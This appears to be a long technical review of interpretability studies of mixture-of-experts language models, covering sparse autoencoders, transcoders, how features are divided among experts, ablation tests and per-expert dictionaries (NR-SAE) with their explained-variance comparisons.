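| None | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| One | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Three or more | 3.1% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

This rules out reshuffled shares as a general explanation. The same experts do keep returning to the same features.

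But they could do so simply because a feature is active on nearly identical inputs. One feature at layer 30 is active only on the `<=` operator in a binary search, and GPT-5.5, which wrote the explanations, called it "Binary search loop condition". The layer's input must be very similar every time this operator appears in this position, so the router will select much the same experts, and they will produce much the same outputs. The shares will then be about the same from one such token to the next, and averaging over thousands of these tokens won't even them out.

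In the extreme case, each feature's eight shares are set once, like the pieces of a stick broken at random, and then stay fixed. At a threshold of 0.2, 38% of features would have one dominating expert, 51% would have two, 9% would have three or more, and about 2% would have none. By this calculation, which is again only for comparison, one or two experts would dominate 90% of features. The observed figures are 89.9%, 85.1% and 92.7%.

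Features dominated by a single expert are far more common than the 38% expected from random shares, and this excess is the paper's best evidence that features tend to belong to particular experts. But fixed random shares would produce something close to Zhuo and colleagues' broader finding that one or two experts usually account for a feature.

### A million narrow features

How often features are this narrow depends on the dictionary. Wider SAEs tend to replace a general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites earlier work in which a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, splits in a larger SAE into features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

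Feature splitting can produce features dominated by a single expert without any change in the language model. Suppose six experts each handle one kind of base64 text. In a small SAE with one base64 feature, each expert would have a contribution fraction of about 0.17, and none would dominate the feature. In a larger SAE with six narrower features, one for each kind of text, each feature would have exactly one dominating expert. A researcher would therefore conclude that experts specialise in kinds of base64 text only when using the larger SAE.

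Features probably split a lot at this width. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the larger SAE's features represent new concepts, and the rest are sparser versions of features the smaller one already had. A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on cases that a more specific feature covers. A general Java feature might not activate on import statements because a separate feature covers them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in one set of tests, with more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. Here, absorption would exclude from a general feature's average the tokens on which other experts might have contributed.

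Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that splitting and absorption affect their features, but they trained with only one dictionary width. Repeating the analysis on the same layer with, for example, 32,000 features would show how much of the concentration depends on the width. Existing Qwen-Scope dictionaries can't be used for this because they were trained on the residual stream.

### Overlap between dominant sets

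Every expert dominates some features in every layer. The fewest features any expert dominates is 83, at layer 46, and the average is between about 9,200 and 11,400. Ten of the 128 experts account for 20% to 30% of all the links between experts and features, compared with 8% under an even split. Some experts therefore dominate many more features than others, but no small group accounts for most of the links.

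Zhuo and colleagues compare two experts' feature sets by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The median over all 8,128 pairs of experts is near 0.0001 in each layer. At layer 30, two sets of typical size would share one or two features out of about 15,000. Around 40% of pairs share no features. On average, 46% to 59% of the features in an expert's set appear in no other expert's set.

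Much of this follows from the earlier table, so these numbers add little further confirmation. At layer 30, a feature has 1.12 dominating experts on average, and 55% of the links between experts and features involve a feature with only one dominating expert. About half of each expert's set of features must therefore be exclusive to it. The average overlap between sets must also be small, because few features are left to share.

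The remaining overlap is concentrated in a small share of expert pairs, which tend to have related specialties. The tenth of pairs that overlap most contain about four-fifths of it. At layer 30, 19 of the 20 pairs with the greatest overlap consist of two experts that GPT-5.5 placed in the same subject area, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. Two of these experts work on punctuation, and another two on garbled characters from encoding errors. This comparison could be circular because shared features influence both experts' labels, but they make up a median of only 12.3% of these experts' feature sets, which is too little to produce such a strong pattern.

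Two experts that dominate the same feature may not be computing it jointly. If expert A supplies all of the feature on half its tokens and expert B supplies all of it on the other half, each has a contribution fraction of 0.5. They would also have 0.5 each if they always ran together and contributed equally. In the first case, the feature covers two situations that the router sends to different experts. In the second, the experts compute the feature together. The published figures do not distinguish between these cases.

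### What the experts' features are about

Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 features from each expert's dominant set at layer 30. For each feature, they gave GPT-5.5 the five passages with the strongest activation, five random passages from the rest, and the tokens that the feature's decoder direction makes more or less likely. GPT-5.5 wrote a short explanation and rated its confidence, with the option of answering "Uninterpretable". They report no test of whether the explanations predict activations on new passages.

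For four experts, GPT-5.5 then classified each explanation as fitting a theme or not. The comparison figure comes from 2,000 features drawn from the other 127 experts' sets.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its sampled features | Share among the other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
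| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These differences are too large to be noise, and they show that the experts are specialized more finely than "code" or "mathematics". Expert 50's features include one for Java import statements and one for database-generated keys. Expert 57's features deal with page layout, CSS selectors and browser events. Counting how often the router selects each expert on a corpus labelled "code" would have grouped these two experts together.

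However, Zhuo and colleagues picked these experts as examples, and there is no such figure for the other 124. Some of the others seem to mix unrelated subjects. GPT-5.5 labelled expert 72 "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", expert 3 "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics" and expert 111 "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". These labels are relevant to the dispute about whether an expert handles one subject or many.

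A more serious problem is that the comparison doesn't account for which tokens the router sends to expert 50. Presumably many of them are Java. If so, most of the features active when expert 50 runs will be about Java, and its dominant set would be Java-heavy even if the selected experts divided those features among themselves at random. Comparing that set with features from the whole layer can't distinguish an expert that receives Java from one that produces Java features in particular. The comparison should instead be with features that are active on the same tokens but dominated by other experts. If 85% of those are also about Java, the contribution analysis adds little to a record of the router's choices.

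Zhuo and colleagues compare their explanations with the tokens that the router sends to expert 72. A word cloud of those tokens, weighted by gate weight, consists mostly of "the", "and" and "of". Even after they reweight the cloud to bring out more informative tokens, the algorithms theme is barely visible, because a reader can't tell from a token such as `<=` that it sits in a binary search. Feature explanations have an advantage here because the explainer sees the context. Explaining every feature active while the expert runs would give the same advantage without any contribution analysis. Herbst and colleagues also gave their explainer context when they labelled whole experts of this model from the passages on which each expert's gate-weighted output was largest.

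### Eleven domains of unequal size

To see how the whole layer divides up, Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each of the 128 experts, using only the words that recurred in the explanations of that expert's features. They then gave GPT-5.5 all the labels at once and asked it to group them.

| Domain | Experts | Examples of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 28 | Java and Android programming; graph algorithms and blockchain protocols |
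| Text form | 21 | sentence endings and punctuation formatting; web forum metadata |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 | coordinate and Euclidean geometry; conditional reasoning and self-correction |
| Applied science | 18 | food chemistry and nutrition; medical anatomy |
| Language | 8 | idioms and figurative comparisons |
| Culture and recreation | 7 | animals and classical arts |
| Entities and identifiers | 7 | biographical life events and relationships |
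| Safety and advice | 5 | refusal constructions and safety request framing |
| Commerce | 5 | monetary amounts and pricing calculations |
| Society and law | 5 | legal documents and proceedings |
| Time and place | 4 | physical geography and weather |

Computing and mathematics together have 48 experts, or 37.5% of the layer. Another 36 are in text form, language, or entities and identifiers, which are not subjects. Deriving the categories from the labels was clearly useful, because a list of school subjects would have had no place for these 36 experts.

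The exact group sizes are less reliable. GPT-5.5 had instructions to form between six and thirteen groups and to prefer one large group under a general name to several small ones, which favours unequal groups. Experts with mixed labels also had to be placed in a group, so "sports, games, gambling, and number theory" counts as culture and recreation, and "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" counts as computing. A different model, or another run of the same model, might well have divided the labels differently.

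Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the inequality reflects the model's training data, since developers now use a lot of code and mathematics. They offer this as a conjecture, because Qwen Team has not disclosed its data mixture. The text used to train the SAE, a quarter of which was chains of reasoning, may also matter. An SAE tends to learn more features for content that is more common in its training text, and the expert labels depend on how often words recur across features. An expert that handled both cookery and algorithms could therefore look like a computing expert only because the SAE had learned more features for computing. Training a second SAE on a different mixture of text would test this.

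### Suppression

Zhuo and colleagues discard negative contributions, so their statistics don't show which experts suppress a feature. They do this because the record of negative contributions is biased. If an expert suppresses a feature strongly enough, the feature is inactive and its score never enters the statistics. Counting only the cases where the feature stayed active would underestimate suppression.

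That is a fair reason not to publish averages of negative contributions, but it means the reported shares omit what experts subtract from a feature. Suppose three experts contribute 6, 1 and −5 to a feature. The feature's score is 2, apart from the bias, and the reported shares are 86%, 14% and 0%. The third expert's share is 0% even though it cancelled most of the activation from the other two. If an expert mainly suppressed features that other experts had wrongly activated, its dominant set would not show this.

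The counts of negative contributions (between one and two of the eight experts, on average) do not show how important suppression is, because they leave out the size of each contribution. Zhuo and colleagues could have reported the ratio of total negative to total positive contribution for active features. The encoder scores are also available for inactive features, so researchers could look for features that would have been active without a particular expert.

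### What happens when an expert is missing

Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that removing an expert would mainly affect the features it dominates, but nobody has yet tested this by removing one.

In the example with experts A, B and C, the algebra alone shows that zeroing A's output and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the feature's score by exactly 2.0, from 1.6 to −0.4, which makes the feature inactive. Blocking A in the router is a different operation, because the router then selects a replacement and the gate weights change. In either case, the algebra doesn't predict what later layers will do without the feature or whether the model's output will get worse.

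This last step warrants caution. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether statistics about experts predict the damage from removing them in three other MoE models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite). At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by a statistic such as how often the router selects them or how large their activations are. They then compared the change in loss from removing only the top-ranked expert with the change from removing only the bottom-ranked one. None of the four statistics they tested reliably predicted which removal did more harm at any of the five layers tested in each model.

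One reason was redundancy among the experts. In the layers Engmann and colleagues tested among the first ten of OLMoE's sixteen, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083. An expert in those layers could produce 87% of a feature, and removing it could still have little effect on the loss. In the last layer, however, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. Engmann and colleagues didn't test contribution fractions, which are far more specific than the statistics they used, but a contribution fraction is also an average over a corpus and needs the same kind of check.

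Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, give a good example of what the check should involve. They used routing data from Command A+, which has 128 routed experts per layer, to choose six families of 16 experts, each linked to a language or a skill. They set the criteria for success before removing any experts. Removing a family had to reduce performance on its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did, and the reduction on any other subject could be at most a third as large as on its own.

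Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Removing it raised the loss by 1.80 on Arabic and by 0.43 on English, the next most affected. Removing the code family raised the loss on code by 0.49, well above the random comparison, but it also raised the loss on mathematics by 0.17, slightly over the limit. Several verdicts changed with the test text or the measure of damage. Salomone and colleagues also examined Qwen3-30B-A3B and found clearly separate groups of experts for languages and for tasks, but for that model they report results on routing, not the effects of removal.

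The closest thing to a removal test on Zhuo and colleagues' model removed neurons rather than whole experts. Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons that contribute most to a given domain, which are spread across many experts, and found that the model relied on them. The equivalent test for a dominant set would be to remove expert 50 and measure the damage to Java, front-end code and unrelated text. The fair comparison is with removing another expert that runs on the same Java tokens with a similar gate weight but dominates few Java features. If that hurts Java just as much, the dominant sets do not show what each expert is for.

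## Transcoders for a whole layer, compared with the experts' own neurons

An SAE trained on a layer's output can show which experts produced something in that output, but unlike a transcoder, it doesn't use the input that led them to produce it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) studied transcoders as wide, sparse approximations of a narrower MLP. But an MoE layer is already wide. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder for a model of its size.

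*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) appears to contain the only public experiment with transcoders for a whole MoE layer. Most of the paper is about dense models, where many transcoder features turned out to be close copies of single neurons. If the same happens in an MoE layer, which has far more neurons to copy, a transcoder may not be worth training.

### Why routing is hard to imitate

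A routed neuron contributes $g_j h_{j,i} w_{j,i}$ to the layer's output if the router selects its expert, and nothing otherwise. The selection, the gate weight $g_j$ and the activation $h_{j,i}$ are different functions of the layer's input $x$. A transcoder feature with encoder direction $e$, bias $b$ and decoder direction $d$ adds $\max(0,\; e \cdot x + b)\,d$, so it has a single linear score and a single threshold. The consequences of this mismatch are inferred from the formulas, not from experiments.

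Suppose $p$ measures how much the input text looks like Java, and $q$ measures how much the token looks like an opening bracket. The router selects a certain expert when $p > 1$, and a neuron in that expert has activation $q$. For simplicity, the gate weight is always 1.

| Input | $p$ | $q$ | Does the expert run? | Neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket in a novel | 0 | 4 | no | 0 |
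| Keyword in Java code | 4 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Bracket in Java code | 2 | 2 | yes | 2 |

The third input is halfway between the other two, so its linear score is the average of theirs. If the score is zero or less on the first two inputs, it is also zero or less on the third, and the feature stays inactive on the one input where the neuron contributes. So any feature that activates on brackets in Java must also activate on brackets in novels or on Java keywords.

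Two features can solve the problem together. One has activation $\max(0, q)$ and writes along the neuron's direction, and the other has activation $\max(0, q - p)$ and writes against it. For the bracket in Java, their activations are 2 and 0, which gives the right answer. For the bracket in the novel, they are 4 and 4, which cancel. But for every bracket outside Java, the transcoder uses two of its few active features to produce a net output of zero.

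TopK makes the argument less strict, because the threshold depends on the other features' scores. A feature for Java brackets could have a positive score on a token in a novel and still be inactive because other features score higher. That only works if enough features outscore it on the tokens where it should be inactive.

A real router's condition is also more complicated than $p > 1$. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the inputs for which the router selects a given set of experts as a region where every selected expert outscores every unselected one. When the router selects eight of 256 experts, each region is defined by 8 × 248 = 1,984 linear conditions. The layer's output varies smoothly inside a region and jumps at the border.

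At most borders, one selected expert A ties with one unselected expert B. Several experts can tie at once, but Tran Huu and colleagues prove that the space near such multiple ties is tiny by comparison. They also prove that an input drifting at random will almost surely meet a two-expert tie first. Equal scores mean equal gate weights, so when B replaces A the output changes by

$$\Delta y = g\,(u_B - u_A)$$

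where $g$ is the gate weight they share. The other experts' contributions don't change at the border. The jump is also smaller than it might be, because the expert that drops out always has the lowest gate weight of those selected.

A transcoder that uses only a ReLU is continuous, so it has to smooth over these jumps. A TopK transcoder has its own jumps, where one feature replaces another, but they need not occur at the same inputs as the router's. *ReMoE* (2024) removes the jumps from the language model by replacing the router's top-$k$ selection with a ReLU, so an expert's weight falls to zero before the expert drops out. Such a layer should be easier to imitate, although the two-condition problem would remain.

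It's less clear how much the jumps matter in trained models. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from OLMoE-1B-7B. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which divides a change in the model's output among the input tokens by adding up gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. For a smooth function, the tokens' shares add up to the total change. Over 120 questions, the sum of the shares differed greatly from the total change when the router could choose new experts along the path, and by much less when Nguyen held the routing fixed. But the path runs through inputs that no real text produces, and it may cross many more borders than lie between two ordinary tokens.

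A dictionary would fit routing better if its units separated the condition from the calculation. Anthropic researchers proposed a similar design for dense MLPs, the sparse mixture of linear transforms, on their Transformer Circuits Thread. Each unit's condition depends on one direction of the input, and if it is met, the unit applies a whole matrix to $x$. In the Java example, one unit could use $p$ for the condition and $q$ for the calculation.

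### What counts as a neuron feature

A gated neuron reads two directions and a transcoder feature reads one, so comparing them takes some preparation. Let $s = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $t = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$ for one neuron. When $s$ is large, the Swish function hardly changes it, and the activation is roughly $s\,t$. The input direction that raises this product fastest is

$$t\,w_{\text{gate}} + s\,w_{\text{up}}$$

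Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations nearly always have positive $s$, while $t$ is positive about as often as negative. If $s$ and $t$ are of similar size, the direction is close to $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ for positive $t$ and $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ for negative $t$. They call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders. They then treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation, with opposite decoder directions.

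A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder matches one of a neuron's effective encoders and its decoder matches the same neuron's decoder. Two vectors match if their cosine similarity is above a threshold, 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions almost never reach 0.1, so these matches aren't due to chance. They can still be loose, since at a cosine of 0.7 about half of the feature's squared length is orthogonal to the neuron's direction.

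### Neuron features in dense models

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for dense Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as other features. In one family of Gemma 3 transcoders at two-thirds of the model's depth, neuron features account for 58% of all feature activations in the 1B model, rising to 83% in the 27B model.

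These figures use the 0.6 threshold. At 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, neuron features account for more than half of activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. The lowest share is 14%, for Qwen3-1.7B. So "over half of late-layer activations" describes many of these transcoders, but not all.

Neuron features also tend to reappear when training starts from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had about 256,000 features, roughly 20,400 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. Quadrupling the width to a million raised the number of matched features only to 22,000. Many of the unmatched features had barely moved from their random starting directions.

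But this pattern depends on the training method. With JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, a transcoder of similar width had 67,000 stable features and 13,000 neuron features, so most of its stable features did not correspond to single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this result but have no explanation for it. It weakens their broader claim that only neuron features correspond to anything stable in the MLP.

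Their next comparison used the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. At the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. This is stronger evidence that the transcoder imitates the MLP mainly through its neuron features. It also shows that even the full transcoder responds to small input changes quite differently from the MLP.

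If so much of a transcoder consists of neurons, one could keep only the most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with 32, 64 or 128 neurons per token. They followed the approach of *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the original model with a sparser one. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

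On their own, the pruned neurons did badly. In Gemma 3 4B the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\, y_{\text{pruned}} + b$$

With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still left much more variance unexplained. Further correction terms improved the reconstruction without improving the predictions. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

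The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the linear map was trained partly on the KL divergence itself, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no such training for the transcoders. A transcoder with the same fine-tuning might match the neurons.

### The experiment on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B

For the MoE test, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose layer 26 of the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each of the layer's 257 experts, including the shared one, has 512 neurons, for a total of 131,584. Counting each neuron's two signs separately gives 263,168 units to match. A transcoder of the typical size, 262,144 features, could in principle have a separate feature for nearly every unit. Its output would then be little more than a sparse copy of the layer's neurons, so there would be little point in training it.

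They trained two TopK transcoders with 32 active features per token. One started from random encoder directions. In the other, each encoder row started as a randomly chosen effective encoder plus a little noise, and the decoder started at zero. They call the second method neuron initialisation.

| | Random initialisation | Neuron initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features that are neuron features | 15.8% | 30.7% |
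| Share of neurons with a matching feature | 25.6% | 44.0% |

Neither transcoder comes close to reproducing all of the experts' neurons. The second has no match for 56% of them, even though it was initialized at the neurons' own directions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski correctly note that 15.8% is towards the high end of the range for dense transcoders, but the comparison isn't very informative because the possible maximum differs so much. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, or 20,480 units if the signs are counted separately. If each unit had exactly one feature, neuron features would make up only 8% of a dictionary with 262,144 features. In the Qwen3.5 layer, neuron features could fill the whole dictionary.

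The share of neurons with a match is a better measure, and by this measure the MoE layer does look different from a dense one. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about 32,000 features, or 3.2 per neuron, matched 78% of the neurons, and a wider transcoder matched 93%. Those figures are somewhat inflated because the matching compared only decoders. The MoE transcoder matched only about a quarter of the neurons. If it was of the typical size, it had about two features per neuron.

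Limited capacity might explain part of this gap. To test how hard copying is without routing, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary gated MLPs to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP with the same architecture and width as the original could have copied every neuron exactly, but it matched only 72.6% of them. An MLP half as wide matched 28.2%, and one a quarter as wide matched 6.3%.

Routing could make the task harder in two ways. The first is the threshold problem. A feature with a neuron's encoder direction will also respond to tokens that the router sends to other experts. Its decoder then has to fit the layer's output on all the tokens it responds to, and the neuron's own direction may be a small part of that output. Consistent with this, some features in the neuron-initialised transcoder kept an encoder close to a neuron's, but their decoder never came close to that neuron's output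 direction. Decoders also varied more than encoders in the dense transcoders, though, so routing can't be the only reason.

The second is a shortage of examples. Shabalin and Piotrowski usually train their TopK transcoders on about 490 million tokens. With eight of 256 experts running on each token, an average routed expert would process only about 15 million of these, and a rarely used expert even fewer, whereas a dense MLP's neurons would process all 490 million.

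The second explanation fits the data on which neurons had matching features. With random initialisation, neurons that fired more often were more likely to have a matching feature. The AUC was 0.79, meaning that a randomly chosen neuron with a match fired more often than a randomly chosen neuron without one 79% of the time. With neuron initialisation the AUC was 0.63, perhaps because a feature that starts in the right direction needs fewer examples to stay there.

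Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report how many of the matched neurons belong to the shared expert, which needs no routing. If nearly all of that expert's neurons had matches, that would suggest routing is the cause.

A missing match also doesn't prove that the transcoder has lost what the neuron does. In the experiments with ordinary MLPs, one neuron fired on opening parentheses in asides, and no neuron in the quarter-width imitator resembled it. Several of the imitator's punctuation neurons, most strongly one for em dashes, still pushed the output in the right direction on the right tokens. The imitator preserved the effect of about 7% of the original neurons without having a matching neuron. For another 9%, it had a matching neuron and preserved the effect.

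The MoE experiment's largest gap is that it measures only resemblance to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested just one layer and report no explained variance, KL divergence or interpretability score for either transcoder. Their results show that a transcoder of ordinary size misses most of the neurons in an MoE layer, but not how well it predicts the layer's output or whether pruned expert neurons would do better.

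### What the neurons of Gemma 4 respond to

If expert neurons are specific, a transcoder adds less. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on Gemma 4 26B-A4B with 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they searched the first six layers for the neuron that best distinguished passages containing the phrase from passages containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the passage that most strongly activated that neuron.

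| Model | Units | Phrases found in the strongest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (dense) | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (dense) | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | Transcoder features | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (MoE) | Routed experts' neurons | 20.1% |

The routed neurons did far better than dense neurons and about as well as the Qwen3 transcoder. A plainer TopK transcoder for Qwen3-4B scored only 2.6%. The gap between routed and dense neurons fits the finding by Herbst and colleagues that expert neurons are less polysemantic than dense ones. Routing itself may help, since a routed neuron already combines two conditions by requiring that its expert be selected and that the neuron itself activate.

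Gemma 4 also has 90,112 routed neurons per layer to search, rather than 10,240, so the search is more likely to find a good detector even if the typical neuron is no clearer. And 20.1% is still well short of 75.6%. The comparison doesn't include a transcoder for Gemma 4, so it's not known how many phrases a transcoder would find there.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how much each expert influences particular predictions. They built attribution graphs, which estimate each neuron's influence on a prediction, for 23 short prompts that included code, arithmetic and factual questions. In each layer, they added up the influence of each expert's neurons and calculated the Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and close to 1 when one expert has nearly all of it. The index averaged 0.92. When they instead divided each neuron's influence equally among the eight experts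 active on its token, it averaged 0.62.

Among the routed experts, the top two had more than half of the influence. But in most layers the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts combined, and in the last few layers no routed neurons remained after pruning the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that this could reflect a flaw in how attribution graphs work rather than a fact about the model.

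If the shared expert is this important, it may be the best place for a transcoder. In Gemma 4 it has only 2,112 neurons, compared with 92,224 in the whole layer, and it runs on every token. Researchers could train a transcoder on it exactly as they would on a dense MLP and leave the routed experts' neurons as they are, though no one seems to have tried this.

### How wide a transcoder would have to be

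Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which they say in practice rules out transcoders for MoE models. They argue that a narrower transcoder mostly learns an imperfect copy of the existing neurons. A gated MLP would be at least as suitable for that purpose.

For the Qwen3.5 layer, four features per neuron would mean 526,336 features. Scoring them all would take about 1.1 billion multiplications per token, about 38 times as many as the layer's own experts use. Training a transcoder this wide would take a lot of computation but is possible, since researchers have trained wider dictionaries, such as Zhuo and colleagues' SAEs with about a million features each. The four-feature threshold comes from work on dense models, and nobody has tested whether four features per neuron would be enough in an MoE layer.

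The extra width could be worthwhile where neurons are least clear. In one test on Gemma 3 4B, a language model saw ten passages for each of two units and had to match another passage to the correct unit. The model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when the passages came from the whole range of activations. A neuron's strongest examples can therefore make it look more monosemantic than it is.

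Transcoders can also combine neurons into features with clearer meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 were active: one that responds to "red" and "transparent", one for colours in general, and one for words that sound alike, such as "red" and "teddy". One of the TopK transcoders had features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". Two of these features were close to weighted sums of four neurons, with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. A different public transcoder had only neuron features on the same prompt. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses the clearer features.

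The same may be true inside an MoE layer. Based on a few attribution graphs, Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that MoE models represent some features as combinations of a few neurons in a single expert. Pruned neurons would show the pieces but not that they belong together, whereas a good transcoder might merge them. However, pruned neurons use the real router, so there are no errors in which experts run, although the router's choice would still need a separate explanation.

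A dictionary can also have this advantage if it receives the router's selection along with the input. Bistras and Johnson did this with a small transcoder for each expert of Gemma 4. Explained variance was 0.432 when each transcoder was paired with its own expert and 0.118 when they scrambled the assignments.

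## A separate dictionary for each expert

When each expert has its own dictionary, every feature describes something in that expert's output, so there is no need to work out afterwards which expert produced it. This avoids the averages and threshold that Zhuo and colleagues needed to divide one shared dictionary among 128 experts. However, each dictionary can learn only from the tokens that the router sends to its expert.

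Bistras and Johnson published the first test of this idea in October 2026, using one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They call their method NR-SAE, after the model's native router, which determines which dictionaries run on each token. They tested whether dividing a dictionary according to the router's choice of experts works better than dividing it in other ways.

### How NR-SAE works

NR-SAE attaches to the 15th of the model's 30 layers. Each of the layer's 128 routed experts has a small dictionary of 512 features, which Bistras and Johnson call a bank. The shared expert has none. For each token:

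1. The model's router, whose weights stay frozen, selects eight experts as usual.
2. NR-SAE opens the eight matching banks. If expert 76 runs, bank 76 opens. The other 120 banks do no work at all.
3. Each open bank scores its 512 features, sets negative scores to zero and keeps the four highest.
4. The bank adds up the decoder directions of those four features, each multiplied by its activation, to estimate its expert's output.

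NR-SAE therefore scores 4,096 of its 65,536 features on each token and activates at most 32. For a selected expert $j$ with output $u_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat u_j = \bar u + W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\,\text{TopK}_4\Big(\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}(v - \bar v) + b^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

where $v$ is what the bank reads, and $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are averages over the training data. All 128 banks share these averages, so they carry no information about which expert ran.

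The autoencoder and transcoder versions differ only in $v$, which is the expert's output $u_j$ in the autoencoder and the layer's input $x$ in the transcoder. In the transcoder, eight banks therefore receive the same vector, and each has to predict a different output from it.

Both versions minimise the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_t \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}_t} g_j^2\, \lVert u_j - \hat u_j \rVert^2}{\sum_t \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}_t} g_j^2\, \lVert u_j - \bar u \rVert^2}$$

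Here $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the set of experts selected for token $t$. The denominator is the error from always guessing $\bar u$, so one minus this ratio is the explained variance.

NR-SAE uses the gate weights only in the loss, where an error on an expert with a gate weight of 0.3 counts nine times as much as an equal error on an expert with a gate weight of 0.1. But both experts' banks keep four features each, so NR-SAE can't assign more of its 32 features to the expert with the larger gate weight.

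### The three controls

NR-SAE could beat another dictionary simply because it stores more features, or because any way of splitting a dictionary helps. Bistras and Johnson therefore trained three controls with the same loss and the same limit of 32 active features.

Two of the controls select banks by the experts' rank, which runs from 1 for the selected expert with the largest gate weight to 8 for the one with the smallest. The wide rank bank has 8,192 features for each rank. It has as many features and parameters as NR-SAE, but it scores all its features on every token. The plain rank bank has 512 features for each rank, so it scores as many features per token as NR-SAE but stores a sixteenth as many.

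The shuffled control has the same structure as NR-SAE but assigns experts to banks at random, reassigning them for every sequence. Expert 76 might use bank 12 throughout one passage and bank 90 in the next. Each token still opens eight different banks, but no bank can adapt to one expert.

| Dictionary | What determines the bank | Banks × features | Features stored | Features scored per token | Average outputs seen per bank |
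|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | Expert's identity | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 625,000 |
| Wide rank bank | Expert's rank | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 10 million |
| Rank bank | Expert's rank | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 10 million |
| Shuffled identity | Random assignment | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 625,000 |

The last column follows from the training set of ten million tokens of web text. Every token supplies one output for each rank, but the router selects each expert for only one token in 16 on average.

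### What the scores show

Bistras and Johnson trained each dictionary from three random seeds and scored it on 250,000 tokens that they had kept out of training. These are the average explained variances:

| Dictionary | Reconstruction (autoencoder) | NR-SAE's lead | Prediction (transcoder) | NR-SAE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 0.518 | | 0.432 | |
| Wide rank bank | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.347 | 0.085 |
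| Rank bank | 0.458 | 0.061 | 0.371 | 0.060 |
| Shuffled identity | 0.387 | 0.131 | 0.118 | 0.313 |

NR-SAE won every comparison, and its worst seed beat the best seed of every control, so lucky seeds don't explain the result. The evaluation had two minor flaws, though, and Bistras and Johnson point out that either could favour NR-SAE. They had already used the same evaluation tokens while developing the activation rule, and they took the NR-SAE runs from an earlier experiment whose results they knew.

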